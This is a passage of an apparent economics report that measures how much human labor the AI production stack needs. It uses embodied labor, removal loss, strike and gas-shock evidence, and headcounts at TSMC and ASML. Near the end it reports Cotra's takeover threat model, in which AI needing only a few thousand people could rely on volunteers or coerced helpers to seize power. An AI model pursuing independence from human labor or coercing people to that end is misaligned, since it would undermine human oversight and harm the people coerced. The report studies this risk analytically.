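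By the same calculation, a unit of computing requires 0.439 chips and 0.388 units of power when every round is counted. Chip makers therefore contribute 0.088 of the 0.127 hours, and power workers contribute the other 0.039.

### From Leontief to Pasinetti

Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who developed tables of what each industry buys from every other. In 1960 Piero Sraffa showed how to divide an economy into subsystems, each of which produces a single final good and replaces everything it uses up. In *The Notion of Vertical Integration in Economic Analysis* (1973), Pasinetti worked out the general mathematics and called these subsystems vertically integrated sectors. He thought economists used the idea all the time but rarely named it.

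Ordinary statistics group workers by what their employer makes, so everyone at a power company belongs to the power industry. A vertically integrated sector instead includes all the labor that goes into one final product, whichever industry employs the workers. A power worker's labor is therefore divided among computing, haircuts and everything else that uses electricity. The AI production stack is a vertically integrated sector whose final product is computing.

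Followers of Pasinetti measure technical progress by total labor productivity, the output per hour of embodied labor, or 1/v. Counting only direct labor can give a misleading picture of progress. *Measuring total labour productivity in the open economy* (Brondino, Fora Alcalde and Casaú Guirao, 2024) cites a history of the cotton industry in which Indian hand spinners of the eighteenth century needed over 50,000 hours to process 100 pounds of cotton. English spinners needed 2,000 hours in 1780, using a new machine called Crompton's mule, and 300 hours by 1795, with power-assisted mules. These figures leave out the labor of building the mules and supplying the power, so the true saving was smaller, though surely still enormous.

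Counting only the labor within an industry can greatly overstate how much human work has been saved. *Changes in the productivity of labour and vertically integrated sectors* (Garbellini and Wirkierman, 2009) compared the labor behind 55 products in Italy in 1995 and 2000. In electricity, gas and hot water supply, direct labor per unit of output fell by 36.5%, while the labor in domestic inputs rose by 9.9%. Because inputs accounted for nearly half of the total in 1995, embodied labor, the sum of the two, fell by only about 14%. In post and telecommunications, direct labor fell by 45% and embodied labor by about 12%.

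### Automating the chip factory

If machines take over all the work in chip making, the labor embodied in computing falls 69%, from 0.127 hours to 0.039. Nobody then works in computing or chip making, but both still need power, so all computing stops if the power workers stop.

Embodied labor includes the human work needed for every input in the supply chain. None of the amounts added together can be negative, so the total is zero only when no input needs human work. If a data center is fully automated but the factory that makes its chips still employs people, the data center's automation share is 100% and labor's share of its value added is zero. Both figures leave out the factory's workers, whereas embodied labor counts them.

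Until embodied labor reaches zero, however, its size is a poor guide to how hard the remaining work is to replace. If machines had taken over the power industry instead of chip making, embodied labor would be 0.088 hours, more than twice as much as with automated chip making. But if machines could learn the chip makers' jobs in a month, while nobody knew how to automate power line repair, the economy with more embodied labor would be much closer to doing without people.

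Embodied labor can also fall without anyone becoming less necessary. If a grid needs the same 50 engineers at any size, and its output grows a hundredfold, the engineers' hours per unit of power fall by 99%, even though the grid would still fail without them.

A positive figure for embodied labor also does not prove that production needs people. Like labor's share of cost, embodied labor includes work that people do only because a law requires it or because other people are there. Zero embodied labor would be strong evidence of independence if the figures were complete, but an economy could be capable of independence long before it reached zero.

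A single number also doesn't show the links from which it was calculated. Santini and Araujo (2024) criticize Pasinetti's approach on similar grounds: it starts from the connections between industries but doesn't explicitly consider their role as the economy changes. A list of hours by industry, like the 0.088 and 0.039 above, is more useful than the total because it at least shows where to look for people who are hard to replace.

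### Machines, buildings and work already done

Standard tables omit some of what production uses up. They count wafers, electricity and accounting services as inputs to chips, but a chip factory's purchase of a lithography machine is recorded as an investment, so the chips' embodied labor excludes the work of the people who built the machine.

This omission can be serious. Suppose the lithography machine took 1,000 hours of human work, including the work in its parts, and wears out after making 10,000 chips. Each chip then carries another 0.1 hours of human work. With chip making automated, the embodied labor of computing is 0.083 hours rather than 0.039. If machines took over the power industry too, a standard table would show zero embodied labor, even though people still had to build every lithography machine.

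The Economic Policy Institute tries to count the labor that goes into machines and buildings. It treats all the income that an industry's owners of capital receive from its output as the cost of replacing worn-out machines and buildings, assumes that 40% goes to construction and 60% to equipment, and adds the jobs needed to supply them. This seems better than leaving machines out, but it probably counts too many jobs for very profitable industries, where much of the owners' income is unrelated to wear. Garbellini and Wirkierman leave out machines and buildings, so their estimate of the labor saved by Italian phone companies may miss some labor that moved to the firms that built the companies' equipment.

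Pasinetti's 1973 paper included durable equipment, and he later extended the measure to growing economies by adding the labor needed to expand production. This additional labor counts if AI must be able to grow without people, but not if it only needs to replace its hardware.

A measure of AI's dependence on human labor should include the future work its machines will require, but not the work people have already done to build them. Most of the people who built the great hydroelectric dams of the 1930s are dead, and the dams still produce power. For these dams, the measure would count only the work needed from now on to run, maintain and eventually replace them.

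For self-sufficient AI, the human labor already used could differ completely from the labor still needed. The first robots able to build more robots from raw materials will embody a huge amount of human work. If they need no further help, building more robots will require no human work, but the total past work behind each robot will never be zero. The formula avoids this problem if l and A describe current production methods, because it then gives the labor needed to make a robot today rather than the labor that went into earlier robots.

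The labor needed from now on also varies in urgency. A data center would stop much sooner if power workers quit than if the people who build lithography machines did, but an hour of either kind of work counts the same in a measure of embodied labor.

### Work that moves abroad

A country can reduce its embodied labor by importing more. Brondino and colleagues illustrate this with a small country that trades with the rest of the world. Its two industries use 2 and 3 hours of direct labor per unit, while the same industries abroad use 4 and 5. The country's second industry uses 0.5 units of its own product to make each unit, and at first it imports 0.2 of those 0.5 units. It then raises its imports to 0.4 units and makes correspondingly less at home, while productivity stays the same in every industry.

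The next table shows the hours of embodied labor per unit of that industry's output, according to four ways of treating imports.

| Measure | Labor counted for imported inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | None | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Notional | What it would take to make them at home | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Global | What it took to make them abroad | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Adjusted | What it takes to make the exports that pay for them | 7.8 | 7.5 |

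The work now requires more labor worldwide, because it has moved to people who take longer to do it. The domestic measure, which most studies use, makes the country appear to have saved almost a quarter of the labor.

Brondino and colleagues propose the adjusted measure, based on a remark in a 1981 book by Pasinetti. If a country can't make a machine itself, Pasinetti argued, what the machine costs it in labor is the work behind the goods it exports in exchange. The formula is

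vᵢ + mᵢ · v\*/(1 − μ\*)

where vᵢ is domestic labor per unit of output and mᵢ is the value of the imports that this unit requires. A dollar of exports takes v\* hours of domestic labor and μ\* dollars of imports. The division by 1 − μ\* is necessary because the exports themselves contain imports, which the country has to pay for with still more exports. Before the change in the example, this gives 4.8 + 0.42 × 4.17/(1 − 0.42), or about 7.8 hours.

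This is a reasonable way to calculate how much domestic labor a country needs to obtain its imports, but it would be misleading for the AI production stack. A country could run its data centers without any workers, export only AI services, and use the proceeds to buy all its chips and power equipment. Its adjusted measure would be zero, because neither the computing nor the exports take any domestic labor. Yet the data centers would fail if the foreign workers who make the chips stopped working. The measure also changes with export and import prices, even if everyone keeps working in the same way. Because the AI supply chain spans the world, only the global measure is suitable.

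Global measures require tables that link industries across borders. Cresti and Virgillito (2025), in *Weak sectors and weak ties?*, used such tables from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, to study how far manufacturers rely on foreign workers. For the Italian car industry and Germany, for example, they calculate how many German manufacturing workers contribute to $1 million of Italian cars. They also calculate how many Italian car workers contribute to German manufactured goods of the same value, weighting each good by its share of German demand. Dividing the number of German workers by the number of Italian ones gives Italy's position toward Germany. The full indicator adds these ratios for all of an industry's partner countries and takes the logarithm:

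D = ln Σ (foreign workers it draws on / own workers it supplies)

Small countries such as Iceland, Malta and Luxembourg depended most on foreign labor in 2019, and Chinese industries were among those that depended on it least. Between 2000 and 2019, measured dependence fell in every Chinese manufacturing industry except motor vehicles. It changed less overall in the United States, Germany and Italy.

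Cresti and Virgillito also compared the indicator with productivity in 15 industries across 38 countries. A move from the bottom to the top of their scale is associated with roughly 25% to 40% lower output per worker the following year. They suspect that industries lose know-how when they send work abroad, but they don't claim to have shown a cause.

The indicator's main limitation for this report is that it compares foreign workers with domestic ones rather than people with machines. If automation halved the labor needed in every industry and country, both sides of every ratio would halve and the indicator wouldn't change. The underlying figures are more useful because they give the number of workers in each industry and country who contribute to a product. A similar breakdown for AI computing would show where its human labor is. But employment data were available for only 61 of the 76 countries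 in the OECD tables, and Cresti and Virgillito left out services, including some that data centers rely on, such as transport.

### Estimates for chips and data centers

No standard table has a row for AI, so the closest available estimates are for broader industries. The Economic Policy Institute estimates the following numbers of US jobs per $1 million of final demand, including its correction for machines and buildings.

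| US industry | Jobs in the industry | Jobs at suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Electric power | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Data processing and hosting | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Retail | 9.9 | 4.6 | 14.5 |

Retail directly employs about five times as many people per dollar as data processing, but less than twice as many when suppliers' workers are included. The institute also estimates how many jobs depend on workers spending their wages, such as jobs in restaurants near a chip factory. These jobs aren't part of embodied labor, because the restaurants don't supply the factory.

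Even the official data behind such estimates can be wrong. On February 6, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics took down its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, from which the institute calculated its figures, because of errors in the industry data. The bureau planned to publish corrected tables with its next employment projections.

South Korea, a major chip producer, needs relatively few workers for each won of semiconductor output. 임 (2026), in the Korean news report *반도체만 호황…"일자리 창출 효과 선박·자동차보다 낮아"*, gives estimates by the Korea Institute of Finance for 2023. Counting direct and indirect labor, production worth 1 billion won (then about $750,000) took 2.4 workers in semiconductors, 5.3 in cars, 5.9 in ships and 8.2 in the average industry.

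Korean chip makers import much of what they use, and the Korean figures don't count the foreign workers who produce those imports. The figures therefore don't show that chips need less than a third as much human work as other products. According to *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다* (홍, 2026), which covers a Bank of Korea report, the domestic share of chip makers' inputs fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024. The domestic share of the chips they use as inputs fell from 36.7% to 13.4%.

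Prices distort the figures even more. Combined sales at Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two largest Korean chip makers, were about 3.2 times as high in the first half of 2026 as three years earlier, while their workforce grew by only 6%. Workers per won of sales therefore fell by two-thirds. But 홍 also reports that chip prices rose, so workers per chip must have fallen by less. In another report, *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락*, 홍 (2026) gives a more extreme example, a rise in value added from 18.9% of Korean semiconductor output in 2023 to 50.3% in 2024. Factories can't have changed that much in a year, so most of the rise probably reflects higher prices and fuller production lines.

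The formula requires physical quantities, such as hours per chip, but statisticians' data is mostly in hours and money. Researchers can partly correct for this by using constant prices, as Garbellini and Wirkierman did for Italy. This correction is difficult for AI chips because the product changes every year or two.

### Broad industries and fixed recipes

The industries in these tables are also broad. Data processing and hosting covers small companies' websites as well as AI data centers, and the OECD tables divide each country's economy into only 45 sectors. Averaging over a broad sector can make AI look more dependent on human labor than it is. If half the power plants in a country run without people and the other half are fully staffed, the table assigns some human work to every unit of power, even if a data center buys all of its power from the automated plants.

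Averages can also hide a small but essential job that only people can do. Suppose splicing high-voltage cable is the only job in the power industry that no machine can do, and it takes up 1% of the industry's hours. In the example with automated chip factories, splicing then accounts for only 0.0004 of the 0.039 hours of labor behind a unit of computing. The table would not distinguish those hours from hours worked by the power company's receptionists.

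Finer tables would help but go out of date faster. A paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* calls it "unacceptable in principle" to apply one year's input coefficients to later years. It accepts that the results may be tolerable over short periods with only about 30 industries, because such broad industries already contain much of their own supply chains. But AI is changing how factories work, so the coefficients may become unreliable even over a short period. If chips became almost free, for instance, power companies might fit sensors to every transformer and send out fewer inspectors, which would change the amounts of chips and labor that go into each unit of power.

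The formula also assumes that making a product always takes the same inputs in the same proportions. In the example, losing the power workers stops all computing, because each unit of computing needs 0.3 units of power and the formula allows no substitute. A real data center might run for a while on its own solar panels and batteries, and a power company with too few workers could put off repairs and supply only its most important customers. Economists sometimes estimate the damage from losing an industry by deleting it from the table, a method called hypothetical extraction, but the estimate is only as reliable as its assumption that nobody would adapt.

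## How much output would be lost if people were removed

Embodied labor shows where people work in a supply chain, but not how much the chain could still produce without them. Removal loss measures that directly. For any sector, it is

removal loss = 1 − (output without people / output with people)

Removal loss is the share of output lost at a stated time after people stop working, compared with what output would have been on that date if they had kept working. If a port normally handles 1,000 containers a day, and its cranes could handle 300 a day by themselves a month after the dockers left, the port's removal loss at one month is 70%.

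The loss can depend heavily on the time allowed, or horizon. Suppose a solar farm loses 5% of its remaining capacity each year when nobody repairs it. Its removal loss is 5% after one year, 40% after ten and 92% after 50. The loss can also shrink with time if AI systems learn the missing work or build the missing robots. For example, a chip factory might stop in the first week and start again two years later. Estimating the loss at several horizons is useful because AI that could rebuild everything within five years would not survive long enough to do so if its power failed in the first month.

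### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector if people or AI disappeared from it. The sector reaches adequacy when its removal loss first falls below 100%, meaning machines can produce something alone, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would do more harm than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already at this stage, since a person paired with a computer can do no better than agree with its every move.

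A sector can reach parity and still be far from independent of human labor. If a sector would lose 95% of its output without AI and 90% without people, it is past parity, but machines alone would produce only a tenth of its current output. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements.

Adequacy matters most to whether AI could outlast people, but the machines must also produce enough to replace what wears out. If 100 robots could build two new robots a year by themselves while five broke down beyond repair, robot making would be adequate for now but would eventually stop. Supremacy is a much higher standard than survival requires, and Cotra places supremacy in AI production well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

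Cotra also claims that every major sector would lose 100% of its output if people were removed, and that this has always been true. Farming fits the claim, but electricity fits less well. Solar panels with a battery could keep a refrigerator running for years after everyone stopped working, and some hydroelectric dams would probably generate power for a while. Most of the grid might fail within days, but the loss of electricity output in the first month would still be less than 100%.

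Over a century the claim looks right even for electricity, because batteries, inverters and turbines wear out and no machine today could replace them all without human help. Cotra's thresholds therefore need a long time horizon. Over a short one, a system could count as adequate even if it would eventually stop working without people.

### Tasks machines can't do and tasks people do more cheaply

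People do some tasks because no machine can, and others only because they are cheaper than machines. This difference doesn't affect output until the people leave, but then it can have a huge effect.

In one row of the earlier table, machines did 90% of the tasks at a productivity of 81, with one unit each of labor and machines and σ at 0.5. Output was 50, and labor's share of cost was 50%. Now let b be the amount of work one machine could do on the other 10% of tasks. If people leave and a fraction m of the machines moves to those tasks, output is

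Y = 1/[0.81/(81(1−m)) + 0.01/(b·m)]

The best choice of m is 1/(1+√b), which gives

Y = 100/(1 + 1/√b)²

| Machine productivity at people's tasks (b) | Automation share with people | Labor share with people | Machines that move | Output without people | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 25 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 50% | 91% | 0.83 | 98% |
| 0 | 90% | 50% | – | 0 | 100% |

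When b is 1, half the machines move. Each half then adds 0.02 to the bottom of the fraction, so output is 1/0.04, or 25. When b is 0.01, most of the machines have to do work they do very badly, leaving very few for the work they do well. When b is 0, moving machines doesn't raise output at all.

Neither the automation share nor the labor share distinguishes these three economies while people are still working, yet the economies fall on different sides of Cotra's thresholds. People without machines would produce 1 unit of output, so removing the machines would reduce output by 98% in every row. The first economy is past parity. The second is adequate but just short of parity, because machines alone produce 0.83 units, less than people alone would. The third is not adequate.

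The first row also shows the smallest removal loss possible in this economy, 50%, which is labor's share of cost. A worker and a machine each earn 25, so at b = 1 they are equally expensive for the last 10% of tasks. If machines were any better at those tasks, firms would already have started replacing people. In any competitive economy with a fixed stock of machines, the removal loss is at least labor's share. Pay reflects what the last hour of work adds, and earlier hours add at least as much, so losing all of them reduces output by at least that share. The true loss can be anywhere from labor's share to 100%.

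To find b for a real task, researchers would have to look at the best existing machine, even if no sensible firm would buy it. Anthropic found that robots can do most physical tasks but rarely compete with people on cost, so machines could perhaps do much of the physical work people do, though badly or expensively, if enough of them existed.

### Deleting an industry from the table

Hypothetical extraction might seem suited to estimating removal loss, since it works out what an economy would produce without one of its industries. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023), a thesis about the pandemic, describes the steps. The analyst starts with an input-output table and calculates each industry's output,

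x = (I − A)⁻¹f

where A is the matrix of inputs used to calculate embodied labor and f lists final purchases, such as those by households. The analyst then deletes the industry's row and column from A and its entry from f, and calculates x again. The fall in total output is the measure of the industry's importance.

In the earlier economy with three industries, 100 units of computing require 43.9 chips and 38.8 units of power. Deleting the power industry in the calculation leaves computing at 100, as if it needed no electricity. Chip output falls only to 40, because power plants no longer buy chips for their control systems.

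The calculation goes wrong because deleting the power industry's row also deletes everyone else's need for power. Dietzenbacher, van Burken and Kondo (2019) point out in *Hypothetical extractions from a global perspective* that economists using the method assume, often without saying so, that imports replace the missing inputs. That is reasonable when only Swedish aviation is removed, since a Danish airline could carry the passengers, but it makes no sense if people stop working everywhere, because foreign suppliers would lose their workers too.

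Dietzenbacher and colleagues adapted the method to tables of the world economy and tried it on the car industries of China, the United States and Germany. In their version, the analyst must specify how much each country supplies to fill the gap. This works when one country's car industry disappears and the others survive. If people disappeared everywhere, the analyst would instead need to know how much the machines in each industry could produce alone.

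Some more flexible versions come closer to this. Dietzenbacher and Lahr (2013), in *Expanding Extractions*, remove part of an economy, such as a single plant, and rebalance the accounts. Hertwich, Koslowski and Rasul (2024), in *Linking hypothetical extraction, the accumulation of production factors*, let an analyst remove only a fraction of what one industry sells to another, and suggest using their approach to study supply disruptions.

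To estimate removal loss, an analyst could keep every industry's need for inputs in the table and reduce only what each industry can supply. Suppose that without people, chip factories could make 30% of their usual output and power plants 60%. The factories would make 13.2 chips, enough for 30 units of computing, and half of the remaining power would go unused. The removal loss for computing would be 70%. With fixed recipes, the loss for the whole AI production stack equals the largest loss in any industry it needs, so raising power plant output from 60% to 90% of its usual level would not reduce the loss.

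Real recipes are more flexible than that, and real data centers don't use up their chips immediately. Over one month, the power plants would matter far more than the chip factories. An analyst would need a separate calculation for each time horizon, and would still need a source for the 30% and the 60%.

### Samsung's missing night shift

Strikes provide some evidence, because they remove workers from real factories. Turki's *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* (2026) reports that about 40,000 Samsung Electronics workers rallied for higher bonuses on April 23, 2026. Many then skipped the night shift, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that output on the memory lines fell 18% during that shift.

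| Production lines | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| All memory lines | 18.4% |
| Least affected memory line | 3.2% |
| Most affected memory line | 33.1% |
| All foundry lines | 58.1% |
| Least affected foundry line | 42.7% |
| Most affected foundry line | 74.3% |

Memory lines make a few standard products in huge numbers and run largely by themselves once they are stable. Foundry lines make dozens or hundreds of designs for other companies, and skilled workers have to step in at various points. The more automated lines lost less output, as expected. But the difference might also reflect who went to the rally, and without knowing what share of the workers on each line stayed away, we can't tell how much of it is due to automation.

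The figures also come from the union, which has a stake in the dispute, and Samsung declined to comment (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*). They measure wafer transfers rather than finished chips (All About Industries, *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*). A wafer spends months in a factory, so Samsung could have made up some of the lost work on later shifts.

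Eight hours is also too short to learn much about repairs. The unions planned an 18-day strike for May, and forecasts of its effect varied widely. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung thought a full shutdown was possible, with nearly 45,000 workers taking part. All About Industries cited analysts who expected output at the affected plants to fall by only 3% to 4% for DRAM, the main type of working memory, and 2% to 3% for NAND, used for storage. It also warned that recovery could take another two or three weeks because the automated lines would need restarting and stabilizing. If people were removed permanently, machines would have to do that work too.

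Even a long strike would have left many people at work. South Korean law requires strikers to keep up work that prevents damage to equipment and materials, and a court ordered normal staffing for that work. Samsung said it would need 7,087 workers a day, including 4,691 to protect equipment and products, according to The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). The union thought the smaller weekend crews would be enough (The Financial News, 2026).

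A strike under such rules tends to understate removal loss, because the people whose absence would do the most lasting damage stay at work. In November 2026, about 400 workers walked out at the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics. *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* (Nam, 2026) describes the risk of serious disruption as fairly low, because a court had ordered key manufacturing to continue at normal levels. The low risk is therefore very weak evidence about whether the plant could run by itself.

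Strikes outside the chip factories can reveal other dependencies. When concrete truck drivers in South Korea stopped work in June 2026, construction at Samsung and SK Hynix sites stalled, according to *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026). The removal loss was apparently high within days for factories under construction, though finished factories had no immediate need for concrete.

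The pandemic kept far more people away from work, but it is an even worse test. Germany's GDP fell by 4.5% in 2020 (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, *What if?*). Restaurants and theaters closed, while power plants kept their staff and many office workers worked from home. People also spent less, so the 4.5% fall reflects weaker demand as well as the absence of the workers an economy can most easily spare.

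### Germany without Russian gas

A shortage of gas, rather than workers, provided a better test of how well an economy adapts. Germany got more than half its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March, Bachmann and colleagues forecast that losing Russian energy would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3%. Studies paid for by unions and business groups predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, warned of Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War.

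Russia cut gas deliveries sharply in June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019 to 2021. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less. Production fell by nearly 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in other industries. GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were partly evaluating their own prediction, but a 12% fall in GDP would have been hard to miss.

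They explain the result with the same type of production function as in the kitchen example. Gas made up about 1% of spending. The first row of the next table gives their figures for a 20% loss of gas, and the other rows apply their formula to larger losses.

| Gas lost | Output lost at σ = 0 | Output lost at σ = 0.05 | Output lost at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 0.7% |
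| 90% | 90% | 87% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If gas and other inputs can't replace each other at all, losing 20% of the gas reduces output by 20%. Raising σ, the elasticity of substitution, to just 0.05 reduces the loss to 2.7%. This is a strong argument against treating an input as irreplaceable because it is hard to replace. But at σ = 0.05, losing 90% of the gas reduces output by almost as much as it would if no substitution were possible. So although Germany's experience is good evidence about losing a fifth of an essential input, it is poor evidence about losing nearly all of it.

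Moll and colleagues also explain why people inside an industry can be too pessimistic. A furnace may be useless without gas, but its owner can convert it to oil if there is time, as one German glassmaker did, and customers can buy glass from abroad. BASF's engineers could therefore have been right about their own plants but too pessimistic about Germany as a whole. Moll and colleagues suspect that lobbying also contributed to the pessimism. A plant manager who insists that nobody could ever run the plant without technicians may be too pessimistic for the same reason, since a different design or product might not need them.

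However, some of what helped Germany would not be available if people disappeared. Extra gas from countries such as Norway and the United States covered about a third of Germany's previous consumption. Hypothetical extraction also assumes that lost supply can be replaced from elsewhere, which is impossible when the loss is worldwide. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that good policy was essential, because the forecasts assumed that prices would still give people a reason to save gas.

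More importantly, it was people who found new suppliers, converted the furnaces and turned down the heating. If the missing input were human work, AI systems would have to reorganize production themselves while it was failing. How well they could do that may matter more than how many routine tasks they have already taken over.

### Trials without staff

Nobody will ever measure removal loss fully, because no government is going to send everyone in the AI production stack home for ten years. But firms could run a partial test by keeping people out of one factory or data center for a limited time, with staff ready to return. Engineers similarly check whether an airliner can fly on one engine by shutting an engine down during a test flight.

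Some firms have reasons to try running factories without people. After Samsung's costly dispute over bonuses, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the company was aiming for chip factories without people by 2030. In November, *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이호길, 2026) reported that Samsung had set up a robotics team to take over work that still needs human hands in its highly automated factories.

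In June 2018, Microsoft began a trial of this kind by lowering a sealed data center with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where it stayed for two years. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. TechRadar reports that eight of 855 servers failed. If all the servers did equal work, the removal loss for on-site staff was about 1% after two years.

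Microsoft thinks the undersea servers lasted longer because they were in nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because nobody was there to bump into them. This may not be an example of supremacy, because staff on land can replace a failed server, so the land-based group may still have produced more. Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success* reports that Microsoft has since ended the project.

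The trial removed only the people on site. A team monitored the servers from land, the electricity came from the Orkney grid, and people had built the data center and later hauled it up. The data center drew 240 kilowatts, while large AI data centers draw more than a thousand times as much and need far more cooling. The result suggests that on-site repair is less urgent than one might think, at least for a couple of years. The trial didn't measure how much output would be lost without the people who maintain the power supply or make replacement chips.

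A trial in a chip factory would have to count every human intervention, including remote ones. If an operator in another city resets a stuck robot twice a night, the factory hasn't run without people, even if the building is empty. The trial would also need to record deliveries, since a factory that receives spare parts every morning still depends on whoever makes and delivers them.

Short trials are bad at detecting rare problems. A factory that breaks down on average once every ten days has about a 5% chance of getting through 30 days without a breakdown. Running the trial in 100 similar factories would give much better evidence about random faults, but little about parts that wear out after eight years or a software error that hits every factory on the same day.

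Testing one group of workers at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a data center's technicians and its remote operators can each restart a failed cooling system. Sending only one group home loses no output, but if both groups leave, the servers overheat the next time the cooling fails. Adding up the two separate results would give a removal loss of zero when the true figure is 100%.

Failed trials of running without people may be more informative than successful ones. If a chip factory stops after nine hours because a robot has dropped a container of wafers and no machine can pick it up, its managers learn which job they still need a person for.

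## How many people would still be needed, and which ones

If a chip factory stops whenever a robot drops a container of wafers, its removal loss is 100%, even if one person on each shift could pick the container up. A factory that can't run without a thousand engineers has the same removal loss. The two factories differ in their minimum workforce, which is the smallest number of people, with given skills and in given places, who could keep the AI production stack running.

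The number of people needed depends on what "running" AI means. Keeping today's data centers on for a year takes fewer people than replacing the hardware as it wears out. The number also depends on how much AI the stack has to support. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. One million agents could run on far less hardware and would probably need fewer people.

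The minimum workforce also differs from the number of people who work in the stack now. Samsung Electronics wanted to keep 7,087 workers a day on the job during a strike, which shows that a company can identify the staff it can temporarily do without. Those workers were mostly needed to protect equipment and products, so 7,087 is not the minimum workforce for making chips.

### Headcounts at TSMC and ASML

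TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for most of the big chip designers, had more than 90,000 employees at the end of 2025. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the lithography company's staff at more than 44,000 full-time equivalents. This part of the stack could need more people than these figures, or fewer.

These headcounts could be too high because many of these people don't work on AI, or do work the stack could run without. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. High-performance computing, which includes chips for PCs and game consoles as well as AI, brought in 58% of its revenue. A company that made only a few designs for data centers could presumably operate with fewer people.

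Evertiq (2026) reports that ASML plans to cut about 1,700 jobs, or about 4% of its staff, even though it expects sales to rise from €32.7 billion to between €34 billion and €39 billion this year. Most of the cuts are in management and support. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, but AI that only had to replace worn-out machines with identical ones would need little of that work.

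The figures could also be too low because they omit suppliers' employees. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, about 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside the company. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and some of their employees may be harder to replace than most of its own.

TSMC and ASML together employ about 134,000 people. Even if all of them were indispensable, they would be a tiny part of the only overall estimate of how many people would still be needed.

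### Tens of millions or a thousand

In a debate with Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If the true number is 20 million, TSMC and ASML account for less than 1% of it, and nearly everyone else works in places like mines, power companies, construction sites and trucks. Cotra wants somebody to replace this guess with a detailed map of the AI production stack that shows what people and robots each do, and then to track how many people the stack needs over time.

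Lee also estimated tens of millions, but in answer to Cotra's question about a very different situation, in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work that robots can't. Lee later said only that the number would be more than thousands and perhaps hundreds of millions. Cotra thought a thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. So Cotra thinks the number could fall by a factor of 10,000 or more before it reaches zero, while Lee expects it to stay high until robots can do nearly everything.

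Cotra cares about the difference because of the risk that AI systems could seize power. AI that needed a million people would need the cooperation of a good part of society, while AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand could rely on volunteers or people it had coerced. AI could then be dangerous well before it was self-sufficient, which is why Cotra thinks one of these weaker milestones may matter more for policy.

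### One person at every site

Lee thinks AI would still need a large number of people, mainly because the work is spread across too many places for a single town full of helpers to do it all. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them.

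Suppose the stack has 50,000 sites, and each needs one person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five after allowing for holidays and sick leave. The stack then needs about 250,000 people.

If each site once had 100 people on duty, the whole stack employed 25 million, and machines have since taken over 99% of the work. The next table shows what happens if they take over more.

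| Work automated | Human work left per site | People needed if they could work from anywhere | People needed if someone must be at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 person on duty | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 of a person | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 of a person | 2,500 | 250,000 |

In the last row, each person on duty works for only one minute in every 100, but 250,000 people are still needed because someone has to stay beside each machine even when there is no work to do. The minimum workforce stays the same as the automation share approaches 100%.

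Letting the work wait would help much more. If every site had enough spare equipment to cope with a fault for a day, one technician might cover 20 sites in the same area. The stack would then need 2,500 technicians on duty and 12,500 in total, even if no more tasks were automated. Microsoft's undersea data center ran for two years without on-site repairs, which suggests that repairs at data centers could wait much longer than a day, though repairs to a damaged power line probably couldn't.

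AI could also use fewer sites. GLOBAÏA's map of the AI supply chain covers 109 stages of production, and at 32 of them a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Keeping one person on duty at all times at each of the map's 394 sites would take only about 2,000 people, close to Cotra's thousand. But the map covers only critical stages, and including every substation, quarry and truck depot they rely on would add a great many more sites. Even ASML, which assembles its most advanced machines in one Dutch town, has staff in more than 60 locations, including engineers in Arizona who keep customers' machines running around the clock.

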